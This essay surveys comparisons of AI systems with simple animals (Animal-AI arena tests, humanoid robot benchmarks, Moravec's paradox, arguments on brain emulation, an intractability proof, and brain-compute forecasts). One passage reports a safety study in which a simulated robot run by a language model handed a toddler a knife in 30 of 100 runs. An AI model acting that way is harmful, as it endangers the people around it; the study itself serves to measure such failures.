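A drone and a bee are hard to compare because they have not taken the same test. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes a virtual arena meant to allow more direct comparisons, in which AI systems attempt tasks adapted from experiments on animals. The small arena contains seven kinds of object, including walls and food. In one task, food rolls behind a wall and the system has to look for it there. In another, the food is visible behind a transparent barrier, and the system has to move away from it first in order to reach it.

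The developers ran a competition in 2019 and kept its tests secret so that entrants could not train on them. The tests covered ten categories of animal cognition. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which replaces the arena's simple gliding agent with one that has limbs, calls the results disappointing. Even the best entries did significantly worse than a child in every category except fetching food, comparing quantities, and "internal modelling", which includes finding food after the lights go out.

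In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and others published a more careful comparison of 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's entries. The children and the machines did about equally well when they only had to find their way to the food. The children were much better at making detours, at remembering food that had gone out of sight and at finding it by ruling out places it could not be. Both groups were bad at using tools. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and Cheke presented a newer version of the arena and tested Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning system, on 900 of its tasks.

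In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and others tested language models in the arena by letting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro control the agent. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. All three models are now more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published scores for the models of late 2026. Newer scores would be useful because few other tests distinguish remembering a hidden object from knowing a lot about hidden objects.

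No animal has taken the arena's virtual tests. A crow that walks round a transparent barrier in a laboratory uses its own eyes and legs, and it wants the food because it is hungry. The virtual version keeps only the logic of the task, so a high score would show that a machine can solve the crow's puzzle, but not that it could do everything the crow does to reach the food.

### Seeing what is easy to see

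Most recent tests compare machines with people rather than with simple animals. They are still relevant to simple animals because they test the perception and movement that even insects depend on.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, each group based on a question that at least one model from a panel got wrong in spring 2026. By November, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8 per cent.

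Random mistakes alone would cause some of that fall. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). But the mistakes were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than it did with text.

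Since the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, their results cannot show how often models misjudge an ordinary picture. By contrast, *HumanSightBench* (2026) established that its 2,876 visual questions were answerable by testing people, without looking at how models did. It also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

An animal that can't make something out moves and looks again, but neither test lets the model do this. A bee inspecting a flower flies back and forth in front of it. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs in a photograph might do better if it could point the camera, or it might make more mistakes with the extra pictures.

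### Moving a body

Language models have recently begun to control robots, mostly by writing code for them. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

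The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra never failed at four of the tasks: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and walking to a goal without bumping a package out of place. Every other model also had a perfect record on the walking task. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes got into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry got into the washing machine. The contrast between the abacus and laundry results is a good example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which are easy for animals, are harder for machines than reasoning that people find hard.

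How much credit the language model deserves depends on what else controls the robot. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the body. Relying on such a controller hid the brain model's mistakes in the "uploaded" fly, but it matters much less for a functional match, which requires only that the whole machine get the job done. A fly's brain also leaves the details of walking to the nerve cord.

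Complete robots often fail to match simple animals. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of the model's output, while a fly has to decide how to land far more quickly. But language models now take the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five long-running benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent over the three months to November, after rising from 17 to 25 per cent over the whole previous year.

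An October test of four slightly older models shows where some of the failures come from. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot at once. In another test, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of what it had already done. Without that record, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement. Hofstadter and Dennett made the digger wasp famous for similar behaviour, although many real wasps did better than Astra.

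*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) found a similar gap between knowing and perceiving. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved safely. In the simulation, they often failed to understand their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, even though its written answers showed that it knew better. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

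### A robot on a production line

Robots do best when somebody trains them for one job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that controls robots directly from camera images and instructions. The company tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

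This was a trial, and the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long it took or how fast the line was moving, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The 96 per cent could mean 24 of 25 attempts or 960 of 1,000. Laboratory results were more uneven. For example, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. The previous model had never managed either task.

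The robot needed extra training for the factory. The head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, says a few weeks of it greatly improved the results (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Other robots learn similarly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an engineer says that someone steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. By contrast, the worms in the T-shaped maze needed five trials to learn which arm had the food, and the bumblebees learned to roll a ball by watching another bee.

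Machines do not always need hundreds of examples. GPT-6.2 Astra had only five practice episodes with each task before its test. It had already learned from a vast amount of text and images, but a bee also hatches with a good deal already in place. The fairest comparison would count only what each needs to learn something new. By that measure, the gap is narrowing quickly for tasks that a model can handle by writing a program, but it is still wide for a job like sweeping, where success depends on how the brush feels against the floor.

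### Which abilities machines have matched

Machines already match simple animals at some individual skills. A few lines of code are enough to follow a chemical gradient as a bacterium does, and a counter that weakens a response with each repetition reproduces a worm's habituation. Webb's robot tracks a cricket's song, and the Bee-Nav drone keeps track of its position about as well as a bee. For these skills, the premise that nobody has reproduced simple cognition is false in the functional sense.

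A second group of skills works only under favourable conditions. The drone finds its home by sight if there are landmarks and not too much wind. Robots walk reliably over a simulated floor and sort brackets in a factory that people keep lit and tidy. The abilities tested in the Animal-AI arena probably belong in this group too, though the models that failed there are so old that current ones might pass.

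But the robot tests mostly measure chores that people would like to hand over, such as loading a dishwasher, which no insect can do. That makes them a poor guide to whether a machine can match an animal. A digger wasp can drag a cricket as heavy as herself over loose sand to a burrow that she dug, and no benchmark includes anything close to that. Neither passing nor failing every household task would show whether a robot could match her. Nor has any machine competed with ccli's worm at thrashing about in freshly dug soil.

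Nobody has measured how well machines can keep themselves going, as every animal does. Pezzulo and colleagues describe living things as acting continuously to sustain themselves and meet their own needs, while AI systems learn mainly from data that others selected. A robot vacuum cleaner finds its way back to its charger, but a person empties its dustbag and pays for the electricity. Someone could leave a small solar-powered robot in a meadow, count the days until it got stuck, ran out of power or broke, and compare the result with the life of a summer honeybee worker, which is about six weeks. A robot that only looks after itself would make little money, which may explain the lack of measurements as well as any technical difficulty does.

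A test of flexible learning would be much cheaper. An experimenter could repeat the bumblebees' ball-rolling test with a robot that watches a demonstrator fetch the farthest ball and then chooses one itself. A current language model controlling the robot would very likely choose the nearest ball, as the bees mostly did, because that part of the problem is easy to put into words, but it might have more trouble rolling the ball.

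## Does failure on simple brains show that AGI is far off?

Step 3 of the argument holds that engineers must reproduce simpler things before more complex ones, much as people learn to add before they learn calculus. But a simple animal's abilities may not be simple to build. Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, two roboticists who spent decades trying to build them, concluded that they were the hard part of intelligence.

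### Why the simple part may be the hard part

In 1991 Brooks based an argument on how long evolution took to produce each kind of animal. The dates behind this table are his. Biologists would now revise several of them, but not by enough to change the pattern.

| Stage | Time taken | Share of the history of life |
|---|---|---|
| First cells to insects | 3.05 billion years | 87% |
| Insects to the predecessors of the great apes | 432 million years | 12% |
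| Those predecessors to humans in roughly their present form | 15.5 million years | 0.4% |
| Humans up to now | 2.5 million years | 0.07% |
| Writing up to now | under 5,000 years | 0.0001% |

By these figures, getting from the first cells to insects took about 1,200 times as long as humans have existed. Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive.

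Elapsed time is a doubtful measure of difficulty. For most of those three billion years, life consisted of single cells, and much of what evolved was chemistry that no robot needs. Nervous systems are perhaps 600 million years old. From their origin, insects took about 150 million years to evolve and humans another 450 million, so insects no longer look like the harder step. The rapid change from an ape's brain to a human one in the last few million years is better evidence that the later steps were easier, but engineers do not have an ape's brain to start from. Brooks himself treated his account of evolution as rough. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 retrospective on his work, quotes him on the "very approximate hand waving model of evolution" behind his layered robots.

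Moravec had evidence from the laboratory. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the result was a shock. Moravec (1991) reports in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Twenty years later a computer could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

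Moravec attributes this paradox to people being much better at some tasks than others. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became extremely efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. *Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which people have to calm before they can calculate, whereas a machine can make the ripples in a shallow pan.

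If that is right, engineers who start with whatever is easiest will reproduce reasoning before perception, and we can infer little from their failure to build an artificial worm about when they will build an artificial mathematician. Brooks would have accepted only part of this, because he thought reasoning had to rest on perception and movement. He wanted engineers to build an artificial insect first and expected the rest to follow quickly. His view keeps the order in step 3 but removes the long wait between the worm and AGI. Moravec expected the AI industry to keep improving at reasoning while roboticists worked up from simple animals, with the two efforts joining in the 2030s. A machine could therefore be superhuman at reasoning for years while still being clumsier than a lizard.

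Moravec's paradox doesn't make AGI as a whole any easier, however. AGI has to cover nearly all cognitive tasks, so it can't arrive until machines can do the hardest of them. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, the paradox is a reason to expect a long delay between machines mastering mathematics and reaching AGI.

### Success on tasks that look hard

Optimists can misread the order of progress too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He wrote that they assumed their programs lay on a continuum ending in AI, so any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

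Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived this criticism and combined it with Moravec's. She argued that people misjudge which tasks are hard because they are unaware of how much their brains do for them. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers described the board game Go as one of the most challenging domains, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder for a machine. Mitchell also warned that a machine can score well on a test by learning shortcuts, such as statistical patterns in the questions, without having the ability the test is named after.

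The record of 2026 is a good test of both arguments. That autumn, the best language models could barely get a dish into a simulated dishwasher, but in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, including Kakeya's, about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya's conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

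This contrast is roughly what Moravec would have predicted, and it counts against step 3. Machines did research mathematics before anybody had emulated a worm, and before any robot could do everything that a wasp does. It also counts against Brooks's view that reasoning had to be built on perception. His defenders could reply that language models learned from text by people who can see and move, and so used the results of human perception without having to develop their own. That may well be true, but it means that engineers found a way around the simple abilities, which step 3 rules out.

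Mitchell's warnings have held up less evenly. Her worry about shortcuts hardly applies to the conjecture, because nobody had a proof for the models to imitate, and a computer checked every step. Her examples of tasks that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines were making sense of what we see, walking down a crowded pavement and carrying on a conversation. Within two years, chatbots could carry on a conversation. So a task that is easy for people may be hard for machines only until somebody discovers a method for it.

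Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon fits Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. It fits language models less well, because they can write proofs and software and, to some extent, control a robot. When one kind of system improves at many unrelated tasks, it is harder to believe that its progress is like the monkey's. Dreyfus could still ask whether the remaining tasks are of the same kind, and we can't answer that by having models prove more theorems.

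But Dreyfus's objection also applies to the argument from the worm. Anyone who measures the distance to AGI by the failure to model a worm assumes the same continuum, with the worm near the beginning and people near the end. If there is no such continuum, neither that failure nor a proved theorem can show how far away AGI is. Sceptics who dismiss progress in mathematics as a first step need another reason for treating the lack of progress on worms as significant.

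### From copying a brain to building a mind

One possible reason is that AGI requires a model of the brain, regardless of the order in which engineers work. Evans seems to think of AI this way, since she describes machine learning models as simplified abstractions of biology that borrow their design from brains, and calls AI "the ultimate inadequate model". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that AGI is impossible because the systems engineers would have to model are "of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model". The essay considers the objection that brains are physical systems, and that a computer can in principle compute whatever a physical system does. Without settling that dispute, an engineer can deny that building AGI requires modelling such systems at all, and can cite chess programs, which play without a model of a grandmaster.

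Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gives the fullest argument for this position in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He starts by agreeing with the pessimists that brains probably do some things in ways nobody will be able to understand. As one reason, he cites a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit that performed a task with just 37 logic gates, which seemed far too few. The circuit exploited stray electrical effects, and it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Neurons have many more side effects for evolution to exploit than logic gates do. For example, a dendrite, one of a neuron's branches, also acts as a spring when pulled. Byrnes doubts that anyone will understand everything about even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future.

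He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a pattern in a simply defined mathematical function that nobody had explained in 150 years. He assumed an explanation existed, and a proof was found in November 2026 with the help of AI. The example now suggests that something can seem impossible to understand for a very long time and still be explained with better tools.

The second half of his argument is that what a circuit usefully does is much simpler than how it does it. Biologists have spent decades on the few dozen neurons that work a lobster's stomach and still can't fully explain them, but their function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes thinks this holds widely, because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit helps, those regularities should explain how, and somebody who has the explanation can write code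 that does the same. The bacterium *E. coli* fits this well, since a few lines of code can exploit the way food thins out with distance without copying any of the cell's chemistry.

Byrnes concludes from this that the key principles of human intelligence will be dramatically easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons, though he admits that this is weird. He sets a different target for each. For people, the target is a list of known abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology. For the worm, it is everything its nervous system does that helps it survive and reproduce, and nobody has that list. For example, a neuron might release a molecule that very slightly changes how the worm twitches, and so how visible it is to predators in a certain light. The molecule might be useful for that reason, or it might just be waste. There could be millions of such details,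 and some might matter only in a situation that comes up once in a dozen generations.

A reader objected that the human brain is vastly more complicated than the worm's when both are judged by the same standard. Byrnes agreed and added a clarification to the essay. He also agreed that a single behaviour, such as a worm's escape from a predator, would be much easier to understand than human intelligence. His argument therefore shows that, for any animal, a complete copy is much harder to make than a chosen set of abilities, not that worms are harder than people. Worm modellers have been attempting a complete copy, while AI companies are attempting a chosen set of abilities.

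The worm may also be difficult for its size because of its genetics. Its genome has about 100 million letters of DNA, or some 330,000 per neuron, which leaves room for individual instructions for each of its 302 neurons. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters for 86 billion neurons, or one letter for every 28 neurons, so it cannot specify each neuron individually and must encode more general rules for growth and learning. Engineers may be able to find general rules that work as well. But most DNA has nothing to do with the details of neurons, and rules that take up even a small part of the human genome could still be very complicated.

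Language models support Byrnes's conclusion better than his reasoning. He expected people to work out what the brain's algorithms do and then write readable code for them. Instead, engineers wrote a fairly short learning procedure and ran it on an enormous amount of text, and the resulting networks are very hard to understand. The engineers needed many examples of conversation and a way to score each attempt, but they did not need to explain how conversation works. People have written trillions of words that can serve as examples of human thinking. Nothing comparable exists for a worm, which is another reason progress on human abilities may come first.

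### Birds, insects and aeroplanes

People who think engineers can build intelligence without copying a brain often point to flight. The Wright brothers learned from birds to twist the wings for balance, but their 1903 airplane flew with a propeller, which no bird has. Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* makes the same point about cars, whose designers probably didn't obsess over how horses work. Both examples illustrate what philosophers call multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can perform the same function.

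The history of flight is also a counterexample to step 3. Engineers built large aircraft long before insect-sized ones. The Boeing 747 first flew in 1969, but biologists discovered only in the 1990s how a vortex along the front edge of a moth's flapping wing gives it enough lift. A robot the size of an insect first hovered under control in 2013, and it drew its power through a wire. A forecaster in 1900 who expected people to build a mechanical fly before they crossed the Atlantic by air would have been wrong by about a century.

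But flight is a single function and is easy to measure. An aeroplane succeeds if it stays up and carries its load, even though it cannot land on a twig, find its own food or heal a torn wing. Nobody has built a machine that does nearly everything a sparrow does, more than 120 years after the first powered flight. AGI is more like such a machine than like an aeroplane. So the comparison with flight is a good answer to somebody who thinks that intelligence requires neurons, but a poor basis for predicting when a machine will have the whole range of human abilities.

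Galois, a computer science research company, does not think cars settle the matter either. Its article, from the early days of ChatGPT, accepts that AGI might arise from networks that look very little like a brain. But it argues that progress depends on theories of how circuits of neurons, a level between single cells and whole brain regions, produce particular abilities, and that the lack of such theories for language and complex reasoning may be the main limit on AI. Language models have since improved enormously at both without these theories, so language and reasoning were especially bad examples, though the article could still be right about some other ability.

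### Whether useful abilities can be separated

Byrnes's argument and the comparison with flight both assume that engineers can pick out useful functions and build them separately. Nobody has shown this for a whole animal. Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks evolved instincts are based. An instinct might help in 500 situations that our ancestors commonly met and do harm in another 499. It would be useful on average, but there would be no simple way to explain its purpose or specify it for a programmer.

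Mitchell takes this doubt further. She describes human intelligence as a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and says it is "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated". If she is right, a system built without hunger or fear may also lack good judgement.

Even when engineers can build abilities separately, they still have to combine them, and the abilities might conflict. A worm that smells food on the far side of a ring of concentrated sugar has to weigh its hunger against the danger of drying out. A machine with 20 separate abilities has 190 pairs that might conflict. Roboticists have built a drone that navigates rather like a bee, but nobody has combined that skill with the rest of a bee's abilities in one machine.

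One of Byrnes's readers suggested that the abilities humans have beyond a rat's would probably be easier to build than the rat's own intelligence. The reader reasoned that rats need many finely tuned structures for particular survival behaviours, whereas the human additions let people learn almost anything. Byrnes thinks the cortex works in much the same way in rats and humans, and that humans also have complicated social instincts that rats lack. He expects AGI to be possible without those instincts, but thinks that understanding them would be very helpful for making it safe.

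In 2026, a system with no body and no hunger proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so mathematical judgement requires neither. This supports separability, at least in mathematics, and it matters most to forecasters who define AGI by work at a computer. It offers much less support to those whose definition includes nursing a patient or running a farm, where perception, movement and changing priorities are hard to separate.

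### A proof that human-like cognition can't be learned

Another argument for pessimism is mathematical and doesn't depend on evidence from neurons or animals. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) said they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". If their proof applied to real human behaviour, it would be a better reason to think AGI is far off than the failure of worm models.

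The proof concerns a problem that they call AI-by-Learning. An engineer has a source of examples, each of which pairs a situation with a person's behaviour in it. From these, the engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses acceptable behaviour in new situations more often than chance:

probability of an acceptable choice ≥ (acceptable behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε(*n*)

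Here *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and 20 are acceptable, so that a random choice is right 20 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*, the program has to be right only 21 per cent of the time. The engineer's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Because this standard is so low, a proof that nobody can meet it would be striking.

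Van Rooij and colleagues base the proof on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of zeros and ones with an answer of zero or one. The solver is also promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true.

An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. We could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If a perfect short program exists, the method should fairly often find one that beats a coin toss by the required margin. Otherwise, no short program beats a coin toss by that margin, so the method can't find one. With a margin of one percentage point, about 10,000 new examples are enough to tell the difference with reasonable confidence.

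Perfect-vs-Chance is very hard, however. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that learning short, efficient programs from examples is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and an efficient method for any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Hirahara's proof uses random numbers, so the intractability result assumes that no efficient method, even a randomized one, solves every problem in NP. Nobody has proved this, but nearly all computer scientists believe it.

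*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to the proof's assumption about where the examples come from. The informal description of AI-by-Learning uses examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires the learning method to work for every source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is only one source, and it is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method could learn well from human examples and fail on the artificial ones that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

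To show that something is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can efficiently learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would work just as well for the trivial task of telling dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness. The proof actually establishes that some patterns, such as the output of a good encryption program, are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

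Defenders could argue that human behaviour contains such patterns, because people can carry out algorithms and some algorithms produce results that are practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper to carry out such algorithms. Including the intermediate steps in the examples may make the pattern easy to learn, and deliberately leaving them out makes the problem artificial. A repaired proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for learning methods that suit one kind of data especially well, as some neural networks suit pictures.

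Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the claim in its original form. He acknowledges that he doesn't show that human-like cognition is learnable, but language models already predict what people will write far better than chance, which is all that AI-by-Learning requires. Their success is formally compatible with the theorem, because theorems of this type describe how difficulty grows with problem size and don't rule out success at any particular size. For the same reason, a forecaster can't use the theorem to determine whether the problem becomes unmanageable at the size of a human life or only far beyond it.

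The breakthroughs in complexity theory of 2026 leave the proof's assumption intact. In October AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem in NP, and held that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new methods are faster than that but not known to be efficient. To see the difference, take a problem with 10,000 variables. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰¹⁰. One that needs 2 to the power √*n*, a rate of growth slower than exponential, would take about 10³⁰, and an efficient one that needs *n*³ steps would take 10¹². (The √*n* is only an example, not the speed of the new methods.)

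The proof by van Rooij and colleagues assumes only that no efficient method exists, and the refutation doesn't provide one. Whether every problem in NP has an efficient solution was still an open question in early December 2026 (*Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*, Quanta Magazine, December 2026). But the refutation does remove an obvious way to strengthen the theorem, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer support the claim that learning human-like behaviour takes exponential time, and not merely more than any fixed power of *n*.

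### How far an unsolved worm should move a forecast

Even if step 3 is false as a general rule, the failure to reproduce the worm's behavior could still be weak evidence about AGI. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how weak, by comparing how likely that failure would be if AGI were near with how likely it would be if AGI were far. Here "near" means that a machine will match people at nearly all cognitive work done at a computer within ten years, and "far" means that this will happen later or never. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

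Suppose that a forecaster who has not yet considered the worm gives even odds. If AGI is near, technology is probably advancing quickly in general, so somebody might well have solved the worm already. Put the probability that it is still unsolved at 0.8 in that case, and at 0.9 if AGI is far. Then the probability that AGI is near, given an unsolved worm, is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 ÷ 0.85 = 47%

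The worm has moved the forecast by three percentage points. Now suppose that AGI required the emulation of a human brain. If it were only ten years away, brain emulation would have to be well advanced, and the probability that nobody had yet managed a worm might be only 0.1:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 10%

People who disagree about the worm therefore disagree mostly about whether AGI requires emulation. Someone who is unsure can average the 0.8 and the 0.1, weighted by how likely they think that is.

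| Probability that AGI requires emulation | Probability of an unsolved worm if AGI is near | Probability that AGI is near, given the unsolved worm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |

The middle rows probably exaggerate the effect, because they use the same probability for the requirement whether AGI is near or far. If AGI is near, it is less likely to need something as difficult as an emulated brain. Many AGI forecasters have also known for years that nobody has solved the worm. Their starting odds may already reflect this, in which case updating on it again would count it twice.

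Causation may also run the other way, because researchers may need advanced AI to solve the worm. Software already does most of the tracing in new connectomes, and AI systems have begun to settle problems that people had worked on for generations. If worm modellers have to wait for such help, the worm will stay unsolved until AGI is very close or already here. The probability that the worm is unsolved today would then be about 0.9 whether AGI was near or far, so the forecaster's even odds would not change. Even a very capable AI system would need new measurements from thousands of living worms, so the worm might stay unsolved after the first AGI is built, until the laboratory work is done.

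## How do animal brains enter numerical forecasts of AI?

Forecasters who try to date the arrival of artificial general intelligence have mostly treated brains as a quantity of computation. They estimate how many operations per second a brain performs and when computers will match it at an affordable price, then expect machines with comparable abilities at about that time. A biological quantity used this way is called a biological anchor. The method requires an estimate of how much a brain computes but not an understanding of how it works, so forecasters can use it even though researchers don't yet fully understand a worm's nervous system.

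### A ladder of animals

In a 1998 paper, Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He started there because engineers knew roughly how to program a computer to do the retina's job, which he estimated would take about a billion operations a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gave him 10¹⁴ operations a second. He placed other animals on the same scale by the size of their nervous systems, alongside the computers of each period. He predicted that cheap machines would reach the human figure in the 2020s, and that robots would have the intelligence of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040.

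The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a similar chart, marking the levels of an insect, a mouse, a human and the whole human race. His estimate for the human brain was higher. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, quotes his calculation that 100 trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations a second, make 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 would buy the computing power of an insect's brain by about 2000, a mouse's in the following decade or so, and a human's in the early 2020s.

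Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, a chip that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $10,000. By 2025, a gaming card with similar power cost about $2,000. Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain is still about 400 times the computing power that $1,000 buys, though the gap is smaller with the less precise arithmetic that AI uses.

Computing power equal to a mouse brain's, on Moravec's scale, has been cheap since the late 2000s, but no robot had a mouse's general competence by 2020, and none has it now. Language models could prove theorems before any robot could match a mouse. Moravec's own paradox, that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning, is a good reason to doubt that machines would gain abilities in order of brain size.

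Both men knew that a computer also needs the right software. Moravec thought it would follow the hardware, and called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software and expected much of it to come from reverse-engineering the human brain. The failure to simulate the worm counts against that plan, though it doesn't affect his chart.

### Estimating what a brain computes

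Most later estimates count events at synapses:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to fill in the numbers for a human. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. He assumed neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, far less often than in many earlier estimates, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. According to one study he cites, firing 1.8 times a second on average would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

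The last factor is the least certain. A computer can represent a spike's immediate effect on the receiving neuron with one addition. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations, to cover things like how the effect rises and fades. His range therefore runs from 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The table also applies his firing rates and compute requirements to two smaller animals. The honeybee row uses a million neurons with 1,000 synapses each. That synapse count is probably high, since the fruit fly's connectome has about 400 per neuron.

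| Animal | Synapses | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 5,000 | 500 to 500,000 |
| Honeybee | 10⁹ | 10⁸ to 10¹¹ |
| Human | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

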